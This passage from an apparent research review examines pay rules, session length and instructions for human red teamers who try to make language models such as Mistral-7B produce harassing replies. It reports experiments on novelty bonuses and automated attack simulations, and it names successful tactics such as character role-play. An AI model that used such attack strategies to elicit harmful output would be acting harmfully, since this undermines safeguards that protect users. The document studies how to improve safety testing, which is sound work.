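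Suppose a tester works two sessions with one attempt in each. The known method succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The new method has a one-in-three chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise it never works. Its chance of success in the first session is therefore only 30 per cent. If it succeeds, the tester uses it again, and if it fails, the tester returns to the known method. Exploring yields 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.85 successes on average, compared with 0.8 from using the known method twice. The two plans also produce different patterns of results:

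| Results of the two sessions | Known method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 16% | 27% |
| Success, then failure | 24% | 3% |
| Failure, then success | 24% | 28% |
| Failure, then failure | 36% | 42% |

Paying for success in the first session encourages workers to use the known method, which is more likely to succeed in that session. Paying for two successes in a row encourages exploration. In Manso's cheapest contract for inducing exploration, a success in the first period earns nothing by itself, but a success in the second earns money even after a failure in the first, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

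The contract sometimes pays for early failure as well. It does so only when the new method takes enough extra effort and a first-period failure is stronger evidence than two successes that the red teamer tried it. In the example, a first failure is about 1.2 times as likely with the new method as with the known one, while two successes are about 1.7 times as likely, so the organisers should reward the two successes. If the known method almost always worked, an early failure could be the stronger evidence. But paying for failure also tempts red teamers to do nothing, so Manso combines it with a larger reward for later success.

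Workers must also be sure of a second period. If the organisers dismiss anyone who fails in the first session, expected successes drop to 0.57 with exploration and 0.56 without it, so exploring has almost no advantage. Manso adds that the employer must commit to the later rewards in advance and tell workers promptly how they did, so they know whether to keep the new method. For red teaming, this suggests inviting people back after an unproductive session, giving them quick verdicts on their reports and tying bonuses to later results.

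The argument applies only partly to red teaming. The employer in Manso's model cannot observe the worker's methods, but a campaign's organisers can read the conversations and pay for a serious attempt at an untried strategy even if it fails. The worker in the model also explores to find a better method, whereas a campaign may want to know about a new strategy even if it works less often than the manager story. A tester paid for late successes would have no reason to keep using such a strategy.

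### Red teaming as a market

In April 2024, Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, proposed pay rules for red teaming itself. The European Union's AI Act had just introduced mandatory adversarial testing for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, but left the details to later codes and standards. The proposal treats red teaming as the production of information, with four separate roles:

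- The developer supplies the model and pays for the testing.
- An independent organiser recruits the other participants and provides the system on which they work.
- Red teamers try to make the model misbehave, and their pay rises with the harm and the novelty of what they find.
- Validators decide whether each result really is unwanted behaviour and how serious it is.

Validators are necessary because red teamers who rate their own success could raise their own pay. Independence from the developer also matters because a developer that chooses the pay rules and reports the results can select the ones that make its model look safe. ZEW, the economic research institute in Mannheim where the three work, compares the arrangement to financial audits, which companies buy from outside firms. Developers would also have a reason to test thoroughly beforehand, because they would pay less in rewards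 for a model with fewer faults.

The novelty payment is meant to coordinate large numbers of red teamers. A strategy earns less as others report similar findings, so nobody has to assign each person a different area. The proposal does not specify how to combine harm and novelty. If the organiser multiplies the two scores, as Rehse and colleagues did in their later experiments, a search that produces no harmful output earns no bonus. This rule rewards successful exploration but, unlike Manso's contract, does not protect people whose searches fail.

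The authors want the process to measure how difficult it is to make a model misbehave in a particular setting, for instance by how much money it takes. That cost depends on the pay rule as well as the model. Under novelty pay, each new finding will probably cost more as testers use up the easier ones, even if the manager story still works every time. Comparing two models by cost would therefore require the same pay rule, a similar pool of testers and the same starting set of known failures.

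Rehse and colleagues also expect red teamers to carry skills from one model to similar ones. In the worked example, this makes exploration more attractive, because a tester with three one-hour sessions on similar chatbots has 180 minutes to use a new strategy, more than the 150 needed to break even. But if all three organisers compare reports with a shared list and pay only for findings that aren't on it, the tester earns the bonus for that strategy only once, and the extra sessions add little.

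### What the example leaves out

The worked example assumes that testers know a search has a 20 per cent chance of success. In a one-hour session they have time for one or two searches, far too few to learn the success rate, and four out of five testers will fail at their first.

*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) reports an experiment on how people search when they have to discover the odds. The researchers had 154 people look for treasure on a grid, most of them in competing groups of four. About 5 per cent of the cells held treasure, and the first find in each cluster was worth the most. Among people playing alone, raising the value of that first find from 260 to 320 points had no significant effect on how much they searched. The researchers think that people respond more to how often a search succeeds than to the size of the reward. The increase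 was only 23 per cent, though, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a bonus worth nine successes.

If frequency does matter more, organisers could give smaller rewards for partial progress. They could also plant faults for testers to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models this approach when people must decide whether to search for bugs that may not exist. Testers would be paid for their searches more often, but they would spend some of their time on failures the organisers already know about.

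Some people enjoy searching, and Manso's model allows for workers who dislike monotonous work or like learning new methods. At $2 per success, spending half of a one-hour session searching costs a tester $3.60 on average, and someone bored with the manager story might happily give that up. At $50 per success, the same search costs $90. Higher pay per success could therefore reduce exploration among people who would otherwise explore for fun.

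Tiredness makes exploration less attractive, because its rewards come late in the session. If testers work at half speed after the first two hours, the break-even point moves from 150 minutes to 180. Boredom could have the opposite effect if repeating the same attack makes people lose concentration and trying something else restores it.

Testers may also find a new strategy but not report it. If the shop offers $90 and another programme offers $500, they have a good reason to keep using the manager story at the shop and save the new strategy for the other programme. The shop's records would then show less exploration than took place. Maillart and colleagues discuss a proposal to raise the reward steadily until somebody reports a bug, which pays people more for harder searches but also gives them a reason to wait. The risk that somebody else will report first limits how long they can wait.

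Evidence from Google suggests bounty hunters respond to differences in pay. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied a Google bounty programme that raised its top rewards by about 200 per cent in July 2024. Experienced participants shifted towards more valuable bugs, and a few highly productive newcomers joined, though the total number of newcomers did not rise. The authors suggest the newcomers may have switched from other work or programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss elsewhere.

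Finally, the example treats using a known attack and searching for a new one as separate activities, although testers may learn from one how to do the other. Suppose that half an hour with the manager story teaches a tester enough to double the chance that a search succeeds, to 40 per cent. Searching would then be worthwhile whenever more than 90 minutes remained, so the session would need to last just over two hours instead of two and a half. A rule that pays nothing for known attacks could discourage this kind of practice.

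Testers can also learn from each other's finds, but pay rules affect whether they share them. *IH-Challenge* split its bounties partly to discourage workers from sharing their attacks. This keeps people working independently but stops them from building on a colleague's discovery. In the treasure game, one find raised the chance of another nearby from about 5 per cent to at least 33 per cent. When everyone could search around a find, players did so more often, but they got in each other's way and needed 8.4 searches per treasure. When the finder had exclusive rights to the surrounding area, players needed about seven. A campaign could similarly give the person who reports a new strategy a short period in which only they can earn money from variations on it, and then show it to everyone.

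## Controlled experiments on red teaming of language models

Rehse, Valet and Walter tested whether a bonus for new failures would persuade red teamers to leave a known attack and search for another. In April and July 2025, they randomly assigned people to a pay rule with or without such a bonus. Both times, the group with the bonus did worse on the measure that the researchers had expected the bonus to raise.

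Rehse and colleagues described the results in an unfinished draft from September 2025 that still contains to-do notes. The draft gives the number of participants as "over 200" in some places, and as 521 and 554 for the two experiments in another. Walter's doctoral dissertation of June 2026 contains a fuller version, which gives the total as 1,075 and changes some of the conclusions.

### How the experiments worked

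The participants were US residents on Prolific, an online panel for research studies, who had agreed to see harmful content. After reading the instructions and answering five comprehension questions, they held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model from 2023. They were asked to make it produce harassing replies, on any topic and by any method. Walter explains that the researchers chose this model because its loose guardrails would let enough attacks succeed for the groups to differ. In the first experiment, the median participant finished in 34 minutes and average pay was £6.41 an hour. In the second, the figures were 37 minutes and £9.79 an hour.

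Software gave every reply two scores from 0 to 1 during the chat. An OpenAI moderation tool rated how harassing the reply was, and a novelty score measured its distance from the group's earlier replies. The novelty calculation excluded earlier replies in the current chat, so people could develop an idea without lowering their novelty score. The software calculated both scores for everyone, but only the novelty group saw the novelty scores.

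Each chat earned a bonus for its best reply:

- In the control group, the payment was bonus × harassment.
- In the novelty group, the payment was bonus × harassment × novelty.

Since novelty could not exceed 1, the novelty group could never earn more than the control group for an equally harassing reply, and usually earned less. Lower pay might have made people try less hard, so in the second experiment the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2, which ensured that the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group. With a £1 bonus, a reply with harassment of 0.5 and novelty of 0.4 would earn 50p in the control group, 20p under the first novelty rule and, if the rescaling adds 1, 70p under the second.

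Under all these rules, unlike pay per success, participants earned nothing for a second harassing reply in the same chat unless it beat the first. A failed attempt took time but did not reduce their pay. The control group therefore already had some reason to experiment, so a novelty bonus had less to correct. Its members could still reuse one attack in all three chats without losing money.

### Less harassment and no more novelty

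The main outcome was novelty-weighted harassment, which is harassment multiplied by novelty on the 0-to-1 scale. The researchers took the reply with the highest product in each chat and averaged each participant's three results. Walter reports these averages:

| | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty bonus | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
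| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Novelty-weighted harassment was 22 per cent lower with the bonus in the first experiment and 18 per cent lower in the second. Novelty hardly changed, so the whole difference came from the replies being less harassing.

The researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance, that the novelty group would score higher, and their test found no evidence for it. When they reversed the direction of the test, the p-values were 0.025 and 0.037. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bonus had no effect. Choosing the direction after seeing the data halves the p-value, and tests that allow for a difference in either direction give 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both results significant, although the second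 misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and the first only just reaches it.

The two experiments are more convincing together, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.008 when combined by Stouffer's method, which pools standardised results. The fall in harassment alone is also clearer, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016. So there is fairly good evidence that the bonus made people less successful at this task, and no sign that it improved the combined score.

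The second experiment is the weaker of the two. To limit the drift in novelty scores, the researchers also compared only the last replies. In the first experiment, the control group scored much higher than the novelty group on the last 15 per cent of replies (0.112 against 0.041). In the second, the gap was not significant on any of the late portions, and it was very small on the last 5 per cent (0.110 against 0.104). The second novelty group also had a smaller pool of messages than the control group (7,640 against about 8,370), which gave it a slight advantage, but its novelty was still not significantly higher.

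### More varied messages, but not more varied failures

The bonus did change what people wrote. The novelty group's messages lay further from their centroid, or average position, by 0.3 per cent in one experiment and 0.2 per cent in the other. These increases were statistically significant but tiny, and suggest slightly more variety. The two groups' centroids were also about 0.046 apart, or 5 per cent of the typical distance between a message and its own group's centroid. Rehse and colleagues called this separation "sizable" in the draft, but Walter now calls it modest and is not sure what it consists of. Some of it may come from the novelty group's slightly more positive language.

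The model's replies showed no consistent gain. Their average distance from the centroid rose from 0.882 to 0.888 in the first experiment and from 0.880 to 0.885 in the second, but the two-sided p-values were 0.095 and 0.185. In the second experiment, average novelty was higher when the researchers counted every reply instead of the best one per chat, according to the draft. None of these measures counts different failure modes, so the experiments largely don't measure coverage.

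The evidence on attack strategies is also mixed. For the dissertation, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the strategies in each chat from a fixed list. The novelty group used fewer strategies per chat in both experiments (2.81 against 3.15 in the first and 2.99 against 3.23 in the second). A cruder search for telltale words and phrases gave the same result in the first experiment, but found slightly more kinds of tactic in the novelty group in the second. The mix of strategies was similar in both groups. The clearest difference was that the novelty group tried hate speech less often, in 37 per cent of chats against 46 per cent in the first experiment and 38 against 48 per cent in the second.

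The bonus may have failed to produce new strategies because it rewarded new replies. A participant who invented a strategy but got a familiar insult with it received a low novelty score. In the first experiment, average novelty ranged only from 0.33 to 0.43 across strategies, while average harassment ranged from about 0.19 for one of the most common strategies to 0.58 for the most effective. If those averages are a guide, switching strategies could triple a participant's harassment score but raise novelty by less than a third. Even in the novelty group, the best way to earn more was usually to find a more effective attack.

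Many participants never found a successful attack. In both groups, people most often sent openly abusive messages, perhaps because they assumed abuse would provoke abuse. Indirect approaches, such as asking the model to play a character, got more harassing replies but were less common. Walter recommends training people in effective methods before offering a novelty bonus. That would probably raise the success rate, but it could also make their attacks more alike if everyone learns the same methods.

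### What happens without the weak replies

Organisers learn nothing about how the model fails from a harmless reply, however unusual. Walter therefore repeats the comparison using only replies above a minimum level of harassment. With the minimum at 0.5, average novelty was higher with the bonus in both experiments (0.425 against 0.406 in the first, and 0.419 against 0.403 in the second). The difference in novelty was significant at three of the four minimums in the first experiment and at all four in the second. Novelty-weighted harassment was also higher with the bonus at the three lower minimums in the first experiment, but only at the highest, 0.75, in the second.

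Walter concludes that the bonus encouraged exploration among replies that were harmful enough to matter. However, the bonus also affected which replies passed the minimum, so random assignment no longer protects the comparison. Suppose each group contains ten skilled testers, whose replies average 0.45 for novelty, and ten beginners, whose replies average 0.35. In the control group, all the replies pass the minimum, and the average is 0.40. In the novelty group, the extra task distracts the beginners and none of their replies pass, so the average rises to 0.45 even though nobody has found anything more original and the group has lost half its findings.

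The published comparison gives averages, not the number of different harmful replies in each group, so it cannot rule this out. It also understates one disadvantage of the bonus. Walter describes the differences in harassment in the second experiment as not significant, but the test could detect only more harassing replies in the novelty group. Its p-values above 0.999 at the 0.25 and 0.5 minimums mean that the control group's replies were significantly more harassing.

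To test the effect of a minimum score directly, organisers could randomly assign people to the ordinary pay rule or to one that pays for novelty only after a reply reaches, for instance, a harassment score of 0.5. Walter recommends such thresholds, but no participant in these experiments worked under one.

Ability seems to have mattered more than the pay rule. Participants who earned above-median bonuses produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment in both groups, though this is partly because bonuses depended on the same scores. But the novelty group did not do better among participants either above or below the median, so the novelty bonus did not improve results even for people who could make the model misbehave.

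### How the second pay rule weakened the incentive

The researchers changed the novelty scale to raise pay, but the change also made novelty less important. Compare two replies, assuming again that the rescaling adds one:

| Reply | Harassment | Novelty | Score under the first rule | Score under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but familiar | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 |
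| Milder but new | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76 |

The first rule pays more than twice as much for the new reply as for the familiar one, while the second pays more for the familiar one. If a participant raises a reply's novelty by a tenth, from 0.37 to 0.407, the bonus rises by 10 per cent under the first rule but by only 2.7 per cent under the second. Under the second rule, raising novelty from zero to the maximum only doubles the bonus, as does raising harassment from 0.2 to 0.4.

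The researchers still judged both experiments by the first formula, so a participant in the second who pursued severe but familiar replies would earn more money and score lower on the main outcome. Walter argues that low pay was not the cause, because the novelty group did poorly despite higher pay. The experiment is evidence against low pay as the whole explanation, but it cannot show what higher pay would have done under the original incentive, because pay and the incentive changed together. Novelty-weighted harassment fell slightly less under the weaker incentive (18 per cent, compared with 22 per cent), but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

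The evidence on effort is similarly limited. The novelty group sent fewer messages per chat in the first experiment (8.5 against 9.3), but the numbers were almost equal in the second (9.5 against 9.7). The draft reported no significant difference in either experiment. The later test counts three chats by one person as if they came from three people, so it probably overstates the certainty of the first difference. Equal numbers of messages would also not show that people put equal thought into them.

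The two pay rules also explain the apparent difference in value for money. In the draft, Rehse and colleagues reported that the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harassment per unit of bonus in the first experiment and less in the second. Suppose both groups obtain identical replies, with harassment of 0.22 and novelty of 0.37, and the bonus is £1. The control group earns 22p per reply, while the novelty group earns about 8p under the first rule and 30p under the second. The novelty group therefore looks 2.7 times as efficient as the control group in the first experiment and 27 per cent less efficient in the second. Walter now calls the gain in the first experiment an artefact of the payment formula.

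### Why the bonus may have failed

Walter thinks the novelty group did worse because people struggled to pursue two goals at once. As evidence, Walter shows that the same strategies usually produced less harassing replies in the novelty group. For example, when participants in the first experiment tried to get the model to promote violence, average harassment was 0.35 in the control group and 0.23 in the novelty group. This makes it unlikely that the novelty group did worse only because it chose worse strategies, though each strategy label covers many different messages.

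Time lost to searching in a short session could produce much the same result without any mental overload. Participants spent only a little over half an hour on the whole study, so a failed search left little time for attacks that work. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Longer sessions would help separate them, because extra time should make a failed search matter less but would not make it easier to pursue two goals at once.

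Besides being paid differently from the control group, the novelty group saw a second score and read extra instructions explaining it. Seeing a low novelty score might discourage people from developing a promising attack, even if they earned nothing for novelty. Researchers could test this with four groups: one that only sees the score, one that earns money for novelty but doesn't see the score during the chats, one that does both and one that does neither. If the group that only sees the score also does worse than the group that does neither, displaying the score is at least part of the problem.

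The score gave participants little guidance because it showed only that a reply resembled something their group had already found, not what that earlier finding was or which areas remained unexplored. Walter suggests showing people a map of earlier findings or pointing them towards neglected areas. Another suggestion is to have people explore widely first and then try to get harmful replies in the most promising areas. The two experiments tested neither idea.

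It is also unclear how far the results apply to other settings. Participants mostly attacked a weak, old model for a small bonus, and they looked for only one kind of harm. Professionals who already know several effective attacks might find it easier to focus on novelty. But beginners would probably succeed even less often against a current model with stronger defences, and a bonus that multiplies novelty by harm pays almost nothing to people who can't get harmful output.

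### Instructions can also change the result

The extra instructions matter because wording alone can affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues collected 228 examples of red teaming, 38 by people and 190 by software, and identified thirteen ways the instructions varied. These include their length, how precisely they describe the harm, the time limit and the incentives.

Time and pay varied widely across the exercises with people, but the lowest-paid and highest-paid participants did different jobs. Those paid $38 had personal experience of a stereotype and attacked chatbots, while those paid $2,000 for ten hours were security professionals who tested computer systems. Any difference in what they found could come from their expertise or their target.

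The review also doesn't contain enough information for a broader comparison. In its appendix, Feffer and colleagues sort only nine of the 38 human exercises by duration and fourteen by type of incentive, and just five appear in both lists. The review does show that organisers limit people's efforts in ways other than restricting their hours. One exercise capped messages at 30 words, and another gave a score of zero to attacks that took too many turns of conversation. Limiting turns discourages slow methods even when the deadline is weeks away.

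Feffer and colleagues started their simulation with five real sets of instructions for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version, and a standard automated method refined them. The researchers sent every attack to five models, including the Mistral model from the novelty experiments. This made 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another language model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

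Attacks succeeded 19.2 per cent of the time with long instructions, 18.0 with short ones and 14.9 with medium-length ones. The success rate was 21.7 per cent when the instructions contained examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. It was 15.1 per cent when they defined harm and 18.7 per cent when they did not. The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. For threats to people's autonomy, such as the misuse of their intellectual property, the success rate against the Mistral model fell from 23.8 to 9.7 per cent when the instructions named a specific harm instead of the general category. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate across the five models.

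The results for detail are the most reliable because the researchers varied it deliberately. Examples and definitions each appeared in only two of the five original sets, so anything else unique to those sets could explain the differences, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the simulation with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same overall patterns.

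The success rate with long instructions was 29 per cent higher than with medium ones, a larger relative difference than the 18 to 22 per cent falls in the novelty experiments. People may be less affected by wording than software is, but researchers who give two groups different instructions in an experiment on pay still risk mistaking an effect of wording for an effect of money. They can reduce this risk by giving both groups instructions of similar length with the same examples, and by publishing the full text.

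Feffer and colleagues' simulation cannot show how people respond to pay because it had no human participants, and they list incentives as "not applicable". They also held time and other resource limits fixed. They measured the attack success rate, which does not show whether a failure is new. They say simulations cannot replace research with human participants.

### No trial of session length

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned human red teamers to sessions of different lengths. The claim that more time leads people to find new failures therefore rests on theory, experiments in other kinds of work, and records of campaigns that differed in many ways besides time.

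Studies of human red teamers usually give everyone the same amount of time or let the time vary freely. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, all twenty participants had 45 minutes, though one asked to stop ten minutes early. Their average ratings afterwards were 8.4 for effort and 5.5 for time pressure. This suggests that tiredness could limit the benefit of a longer session, but the study had no group that worked longer to test this.

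*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) comes closer to the right method, although it varied the model's computing time rather than the testers' working time. Forty red teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings for how much computation it used before answering. The researchers randomised the order of the settings, hid them from the testers and rotated testers between batches. At each setting the testers had to produce 20 new prompts that worked, and the researchers counted the attempts this took. The model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest setting.

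A trial of session length could use the same random assignment, but it would have to fix the time and count the findings, instead of fixing the number of findings. It also could not hide the session length, because people need to know how long they have before they can decide whether to search. Knowing this may change their behaviour. In the shop example, a tester with half an hour should use the manager story throughout, while one with four hours should search first and get no discounts in the first half-hour. Researchers could therefore compare the first half-hour of both groups. If the people with more time have fewer early successes but try more strategies, expecting a long session has encouraged them to explore. If the two groups look the same in that period, any extra discoveries probably come from the extra time alone.

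Long sessions also attract different people from short ones. To avoid this, the organisers could recruit only people willing to work the longer session and assign session lengths afterwards. They would have to pay both groups the same hourly rate, although people in the longer session would still earn more in total.

The size and cost of such a trial can be roughly estimated from the novelty experiments. With the same outcome as the first experiment and a two-sided test, a trial would need about 520 participants for about an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in that experiment, and about 1,060 for an 80 per cent chance. If half of the 1,060 worked for thirty minutes and half for two hours, they would work 1,325 hours in total. That would cost about £13,000 at the average rate in the second experiment, but $265,000 at the $200 an hour that the security professionals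 earned. Cost may explain why nobody has run such a trial with experts, but a trial with crowdworkers looks affordable.

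## Experiments on time, pay and originality in other kinds of work

Studies of ordinary software testing are the closest substitute for a trial of session length in red teaming, because software testers also look for faults that somebody else may already have reported. Studies of creative tasks, such as inventing puzzles or running a simulated business, are more useful for understanding the effects of pay.

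### Many short sessions or a few long ones

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, had 130 students at Aalto University in Finland look for defects in the text editor jEdit. The researchers had planted 24 defects in the features under test, and the students also found real ones. In the first year, 79 students had two hours in a supervised classroom. In the second, 51 students tested the same features on their own for as long as they liked, and reported spending 9.87 hours on average. Both groups' grades depended on the number of defects they found and the quality of their reports and logs.

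A student with unlimited time found 11.3 defects on average, compared with 7.6 for a student with two hours. But the two-hour students found more than three times as many per hour, and different students found different defects. To see what groups of various sizes would have found, Mäntylä and Itkonen combined the reports of randomly chosen students, who had all worked separately. For the same total hours, many short sessions did better:

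| Total hours (approximate) | Students with unlimited time | Different defects found | Students with two hours | Different defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11.3 | 5 | 19.3 |
| 20 | 2 | 17.0 | 10 | 25.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 25.4 | 25 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 32.5 | 50 | 43.4 |

Suppose the organisers have five students working two hours each and can add about 40 more hours of work. If the same five students work longer, the total rises from 19.3 defects to 25.4. If twenty more students work two hours each, it rises to 35.6. Few of the defects seem to have needed a long session, since forty students working two hours each found 40.9 on average and forty with unlimited time found only 44.4.

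Larger groups also produce more reports to read. Judging from the published percentages, five students with two hours each submitted about 46 reports, of which 19 described different defects, 18 or 19 were duplicates and eight or nine were invalid. One student with unlimited time submitted about 15, of which four were invalid. Mäntylä and Itkonen looked for the group size that best balanced defects found against useless reports. If duplicates took no effort to remove, the best size was 17 students with two hours each or seven with unlimited time. If duplicates were as much of a nuisance as invalid reports, the best sizes were five and three. A red teaming campaign in which experts read every conversation is probably closer to the second case.

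It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the deadline itself. Five people bring more ideas than one, and people stop noticing faults in an area they have worked on for hours. The students with unlimited time may also have kept working long after they last found anything, because they wanted a good grade and didn't know when to stop. An earlier study by Biffl and Halling, which Mäntylä and Itkonen describe, suggests that extra people don't fully explain the advantage. Its participants read a requirements document with no deadline, and the researchers counted the defects found after two, four and six hours. Three people reading for two hours found 22.5 per cent of the defects, and one person reading for six hours found 21 per cent.

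The jEdit comparison was also not randomised. The groups came from successive years of a course, and only one worked under supervision, while the other reported its own hours. The earlier year's students spent another two hours testing a different part of the program, which may have given them useful practice.

Still, the result agrees with the shop example, in which ten one-hour sessions with a bonus found more new strategies than two five-hour sessions. The main difficulty in applying the result to red teaming is that two hours is short for a software tester and long for a crowdworker. Some attacks also depend on a long conversation or many failed attempts, whereas a fault in a text editor may take only minutes to trigger. The best split of hours depends on how hard the failures are to find. In *How many individuals to use in a QA task with fixed total effort?* (2012), Mäntylä, Petersen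 and Pfahl analysed data from an earlier student experiment and found that the best number of people varied with how easy each defect was to find and with the size of the budget.

### Extra time and originality

Most of the results reviewed in *Time pressure in software engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) suggest that time pressure raises productivity in software work but lowers quality. The first version of the review (2019) found relevant evidence in 88 of the 5,332 papers examined. A later summary for practitioners by the same team, *What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (2021), adds that time pressure harms the people working under it. The jEdit students only partly fit the pattern of higher productivity and lower quality. Those with a deadline found fewer defects each, but 82 per cent of their findings were valid, compared with 73 per cent for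 those without one.

The effect of time limits may depend on the kind of work. Mäntylä and Itkonen describe an experiment by Topi and colleagues in which students wrote database queries under limits of 4 to 21 minutes, and time pressure did not affect their performance. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest that people can search faster when they have to, but can't solve a problem any faster. In red teaming, trying the manager story in ten wordings is a search, and a deadline might well speed it up. Devising a strategy that nobody has used is closer to solving a problem, so a deadline may only leave less time for it.

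Erat and Gneezy (2015), in *Incentives for creativity*, varied both time and pay in one experiment. They asked 257 people to design a rebus, a puzzle in which words or pictures stand for a hidden phrase, and randomly gave them either ten minutes or up to an hour. Eight judges then rated each puzzle's creativity from 1 to 10. The longer limit raised the average rating by 0.10 points with a standard error of 0.16, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

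Participants allowed an hour used only 14 to 19 minutes on average, depending on how the researchers paid them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about offering people more time than about having them work longer. Among people with the longer limit, those who spent more time did not get significantly higher ratings, but they had chosen when to stop. To test the effect of working longer, researchers would have to pay red teamers for the full session or require them to stay.

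Extra time may help more with some guidance on how to use it. In another study that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, telling people that more defects remained and giving them longer to look produced very few additional finds. People found more when asked to work out why each known defect had occurred and use the answer to look for others. Red teamers could do the same by asking why an attack worked before starting the next one.

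### Paying only for later results

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's theory that tolerating early failure and rewarding late success encourage exploration. Their participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, in sessions of about an hour. Each round, they chose a location, a recipe, a colour and a price, then saw their profit and a customer's comment. They also had a letter in which the previous manager described a mixture that sold well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. Selling at the school was more profitable, but only with a very different mixture.

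The letter had much the same role as a well-known attack, since it gave everyone a method that worked and that they could improve slightly or abandon. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three contracts:

| Contract | People | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | People at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage per round | 51 | 60% | about 60% |
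| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | about 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | about 80% |

People who earned a share of all their profits mostly refined the manager's mixture. When they did explore, they gave up sooner than people on the late-profit contract, whose early rounds didn't count towards their pay. The more cautious among the people who shared all their profits were also less likely to find the best strategy. The fixed-wage group explored somewhat more than they did, but only 55 per cent of its members kept careful records of what they had tried, against 82 per cent with the late-profit contract. The evidence that a fixed wage beat ordinary profit sharing (p = 0.09 for the difference in final location) is weaker than the evidence for the late-profit contract.

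Two more groups had the late-profit contract, but each person's game would end after ten rounds if they had made less than 800 francs (the game's currency) in profit. In one group, only 45 per cent of the 71 people finished at the school. The 78 people in the other group were promised 250 francs if their game ended early, and 65 per cent of them finished at the school. Both results fit Manso's argument that people explore less when an early failure can end their work.

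A similar rule would change which strategy earns more in the shop example. In a one-hour session with ordinary pay per success, a tester earns more by using the manager story throughout (4.8 successes) than by searching first (3.0). If only successes in the second half-hour were paid, the manager story would yield 2.4 paid successes and searching first would still yield 3.0. Testers could reuse an attack from the unpaid half in the paid half, but that does no harm if the attack is new.

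Exploring was easier in the lemonade game than it is likely to be in red teaming. The game had only three locations, and the letter hinted that other places might need a different approach. Most people who left the business district ended up at the school, so the contracts mainly affected whether people left. In the shop example, by contrast, four out of five searches find nothing.

The game also had one best answer, and a red-teaming campaign needs only one person to report each failure. Among five people on the ordinary profit-sharing contract, the chance of at least one finishing at the school is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. The choice of contract matters more for failures that few people find. If a different contract raised each tester's chance of finding such a failure from 2 to 4 per cent, a team of twenty's chance of finding it would rise from 33 to 56 per cent.

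Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### Paying for more ideas or for more original ones

The novelty bonus in Rehse and colleagues' chatbot experiments did not produce more novel replies. Experiments on creative work have also found it hard to increase originality by paying for it directly, though in some, paying for more ideas worked better.

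Sarrazin (2026), in *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, assigned 160 groups of three to receive either a flat payment or prizes based on their rank in quantity, quality or originality. The groups wrote pairs of clues to help another participant guess a target word, without using the most obvious associations. Members first worked alone, then commented on each other's ideas, revised them and chose one pair to submit. Quality depended on how many attempts the guesser needed. Originality was the distance between the embeddings of the clues and the target word, a measure related to the novelty score in the chatbot experiments.

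Paying for quantity increased both the number of ideas and their average originality. It also did better than the other pay rules at producing submissions that were highly original and still let the guesser find the word. Paying for quality improved it, but paying for originality did not make ideas more original. Sarrazin suggests that people were unsure what would count as original. Every group saw its scores after each of the six rounds, so people evidently could not learn this from scores alone.

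The groups also tended to discard their most original ideas. Average originality fell from 61.8 when people worked alone to 60.8 after they revised their ideas and 59.4 for the submitted pairs. The same pattern appeared when the researcher paid for originality. Red teamers who choose their best conversations to submit could have the same bias, which is another reason to log every attempt.

Sarrazin's measure compares an idea with the target word, not with other people's ideas, so it can't distinguish new ideas from duplicates. Ten groups could submit the same remote pair of clues and all score highly, but in red teaming this would count as one new finding and nine duplicates.

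Laske, Römer and Schröder (2024), in *Piece-Rate Incentives and Idea Generation*, paid individuals to illustrate words. Paying for each idea increased the number that were both original and of high quality. A flat rate per idea did at least as well as a rate adjusted for quality or originality. In an early account of this work, Laske and Schröder (2015) reported that paying for quantity, alone or combined with novelty, increased novelty and reduced average quality. The increase in novelty may not be reliable, because later results from the same design showed no effect on average originality. But pay can increase the number of original ideas even if the average stays the same. If one idea in ten is original, a person who produces thirty ideas instead of twenty will have three original ones instead of two. The third idea helps a red-teaming campaign meant to cover many failure modes, but it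 would not show up in a comparison of averages.

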